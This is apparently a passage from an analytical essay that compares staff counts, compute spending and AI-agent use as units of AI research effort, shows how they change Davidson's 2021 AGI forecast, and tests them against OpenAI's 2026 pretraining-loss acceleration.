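Real labs show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure equals an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the 2023 total. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew roughly fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

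Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute spending. The employee counts in Epoch AI's company database imply that Anthropic's staff has roughly tripled each year and OpenAI's has grown about 1.7-fold. Over three years, the annual growth rates for staff and compute would multiply Anthropic's staff by 27 and its compute spending by 64, and OpenAI's staff by 5 and its compute spending by 27. The choice between people and compute therefore changes measured growth more at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

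These counts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and they are uncertain. Market-research firms have estimated OpenAI's recent staff at about twice the number in press reports, although the two kinds of source agreed until the end of 2023. Using the higher estimates could raise the measured growth from fivefold to tenfold.

Compute spending also has problems as a unit, because it is not the same as physical compute. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. That capacity rose nearly tenfold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and gets a 17-fold rise, from 103,000 to about 1.7 million. Computing power grew faster than electrical power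 because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's spending, at threefold a year, would have risen about ninefold in two years.

Counting chips can also misstate growth in computing power. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. Chip prices also change for reasons unrelated to calculation speed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

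Much of this compute isn't used for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025, but if R&D's earlier share was two-thirds, its capacity for R&D would have grown only 3.4-fold. Measuring total compute can therefore make a lab with fast-growing sales appear to be expanding its research faster than it is.

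Anthropic's growth also isn't representative of the whole field. It started small, and small organizations can grow quickly for a while. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, well below Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Some of Anthropic's growth is also a transfer from other companies. For example, SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which raises Anthropic's compute use without adding to the world's supply.

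### What growth rates did to Davidson's forecast

The choice of unit can change a forecast because it changes the measured growth rate. In 2021, Davidson tested how a range of growth rates affected the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, increasing the growth in researchers from 3% to 21% a year raised that chance from 3.2% to 11%.

The formula behind these numbers is short. After n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), where N is the inverse of the first-trial probability. To find the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, multiply the chances of failure together and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves almost exactly

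chance of success = m / (N + n + m)

Davidson's figures follow if a normal year of research, with 4.3% growth, keeps the 1 in 300 chance. Such a year contains about 4.2 trials of 1% each, so N for a single trial is about 1,270. The rest is arithmetic:

| Growth in researchers per year | Failed trials, 1956–2020 | Trials, 2021–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 190 | 48 | 3.2% |
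| 4.3% | 271 | 68 | 4.2% |
| 11% | 671 | 168 | 8% |
| 21% | 1,226 | 307 | 11% |

Multiplying the growth rate by seven raises the chance only 3.5-fold, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. With constant growth, the chance stays below 20% however fast effort grows, because the 16 years after 2020 are a quarter as long as the 64 years before, so m is always a quarter of n.

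This lets us estimate how much the corrections for other units would matter. If the average quality of researchers fell by 2% a year, effort would grow by 9% instead of 11%, and Davidson's 8% would become about 7%. Counting a year in industry as three years at a university would raise Davidson's estimate to about 9%. Adjusting for larger teams would raise or lower it by about half a percentage point. The first-trial probability matters far more. When Davidson used calendar years as trials, raising that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised the estimate from 1% to 9%.

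Switching to compute makes a bigger difference than any reweighting of people. Davidson's central estimate rises from 8% with researcher-years to 15% with compute. Part of that increase comes from the starting date rather than the unit. For compute, he gave half the weight to a later start, when the computing power needed to run a human brain first became affordable, and a later start leaves fewer past failures to lower the estimate.

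These outputs all date from 2021. They show how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, but they are not current odds. Davidson assumed that spending on compute for the largest single system would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay constant. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but that is a whole lab's budget and isn't directly comparable. If half of it goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D share goes to final training runs, roughly the proportions of recent years, final runs alone will cost about $2.5 billion. Even divided among several models, that spending would probably reach the level assumed for 2036 about ten years early.

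Davidson also assumed that the number of researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year after that. That assumption may still be reasonable for the number of people across the whole field, but it is out of date as a measure of research labour because it leaves out AI agents.

Coding agents could also make average productivity change much faster than before. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies that these agents have more than doubled what individual researchers can do. If the doubling took two years, the average weight rose by 41% a year, a much larger change than a 2% annual decline from weaker recruits.

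### Why recent years count for most

A sudden change in growth affects the forecast through the cumulative total of effort, since each trial is a 1% increase in that total. When the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year for a long time, half of all researcher-years date from the last 6.6 years. At 21% growth, half date from the last 3.6 years. Misjudging the quality of researchers over the last five years can therefore make the estimate of today's total badly wrong, while the same mistake about the 1960s has almost no effect.

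Suppose that after decades of growth at 11% a year, the number of researchers starts doubling every year. Within three years, the cumulative total of researcher-years slightly more than doubles, which makes about 72 trials, compared with 31 at the old rate. The headcount rises eightfold in that time, but the cumulative total grows more slowly at first because it includes all the earlier researcher-years.

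The same arithmetic can show a large increase in effort even when the number of units stays the same. Twelve labs with a combined 60 lab-years will triple that total in ten years without anyone founding another lab, which amounts to 110 trials. In the following decade, the same 12 labs would add only 51 trials. A short history can therefore matter as much as fast growth, and organizations have a much shorter history in AI than researchers do.

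### A test on OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another way to judge a unit is to check whether the growth of effort measured in that unit speeds up when progress does. A rough test became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking how well models predict text is key to understanding progress in AI.

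The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, which would fall to 0.69 if the chance were 50%.

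*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A year of progress at the old pace raised the typical probability given to the right token by about 2%, and a year at the new pace would raise it by 17%.

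If a unit tracks progress, effort measured in that unit should also have started growing faster, preferably a little earlier, because research takes time to reach a finished model. It wouldn't have to grow exactly seven times as fast. But even if every doubling of effective compute lowered the loss by the same amount, the new pace would require seven doublings in the time that one used to take, and in practice the gains from each doubling usually shrink.

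Neither OpenAI's staff nor its total compute shows such a jump. Its staff grew an average of 1.7-fold a year, and its compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Planned spending for 2026 is about three times that of 2025. By contrast, OpenAI reports that median agent use in its research department, measured by the amount of text that agents produced, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025.

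The dates make agent use a poor explanation for how the faster pace began, though it otherwise seems the best one. At OpenAI, agent running time didn't overtake human working time until June. Researchers must have done most of the work behind a model released in February or March before agents became important. Agents may have helped to keep up the faster pace later in the year.

Another explanation doesn't require a surge in current effort. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it had been unable to exploit before. gw doesn't claim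 to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

If gw is right, year-by-year comparisons are misleading for every unit. Headcount would show two years of effort with little result, then a burst of results with little extra effort. Total compute would also mislead, because it doesn't show how much compute goes into pretraining. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop came from using more training compute.

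### Other yardsticks, other dates

The loss may also be a poor measure of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Over that period OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Judged by loss alone, most of the research effort of those years would appear to have achieved nothing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, also notes that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning.

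OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small.

Capability tests give different dates for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, researchers at METR hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from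 producing more text as they work.

A forecaster who tested units against the loss would therefore look for an input that began growing faster shortly before February 2026, while one who used capability scores would look for one that did so in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause.

Even a perfect measure of progress would not separate the effects of the different inputs. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with agent use, but the company notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Staff, compute, agents and the delayed results of earlier research could all have contributed to the same change in the rate of progress, and many different weightings of them would fit that change equally well.

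Data is another candidate, and none of the four units counts it separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. People collected and filtered that data, so a headcount includes their effort in principle, but a list of famous architectural ideas would miss it. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

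It can be hard to divide credit for a gain between labour and compute, because some methods help little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times as large. The researchers who thought of it did the same work in both cases. If a lab then buys enough chips for the large run, the gain depends on both the idea and the chips, so there is no single correct way to divide it between labour and compute.

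Comparing labs would be more informative than studying one. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs gained from the same large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Because the accelerations came a year apart, researchers could check how each lab's staff, R&D compute and agent use changed before its scores accelerated. An input that surged before only one acceleration would be a weak candidate for the common cause. Two labs are still a tiny sample, and neither has published all three series.
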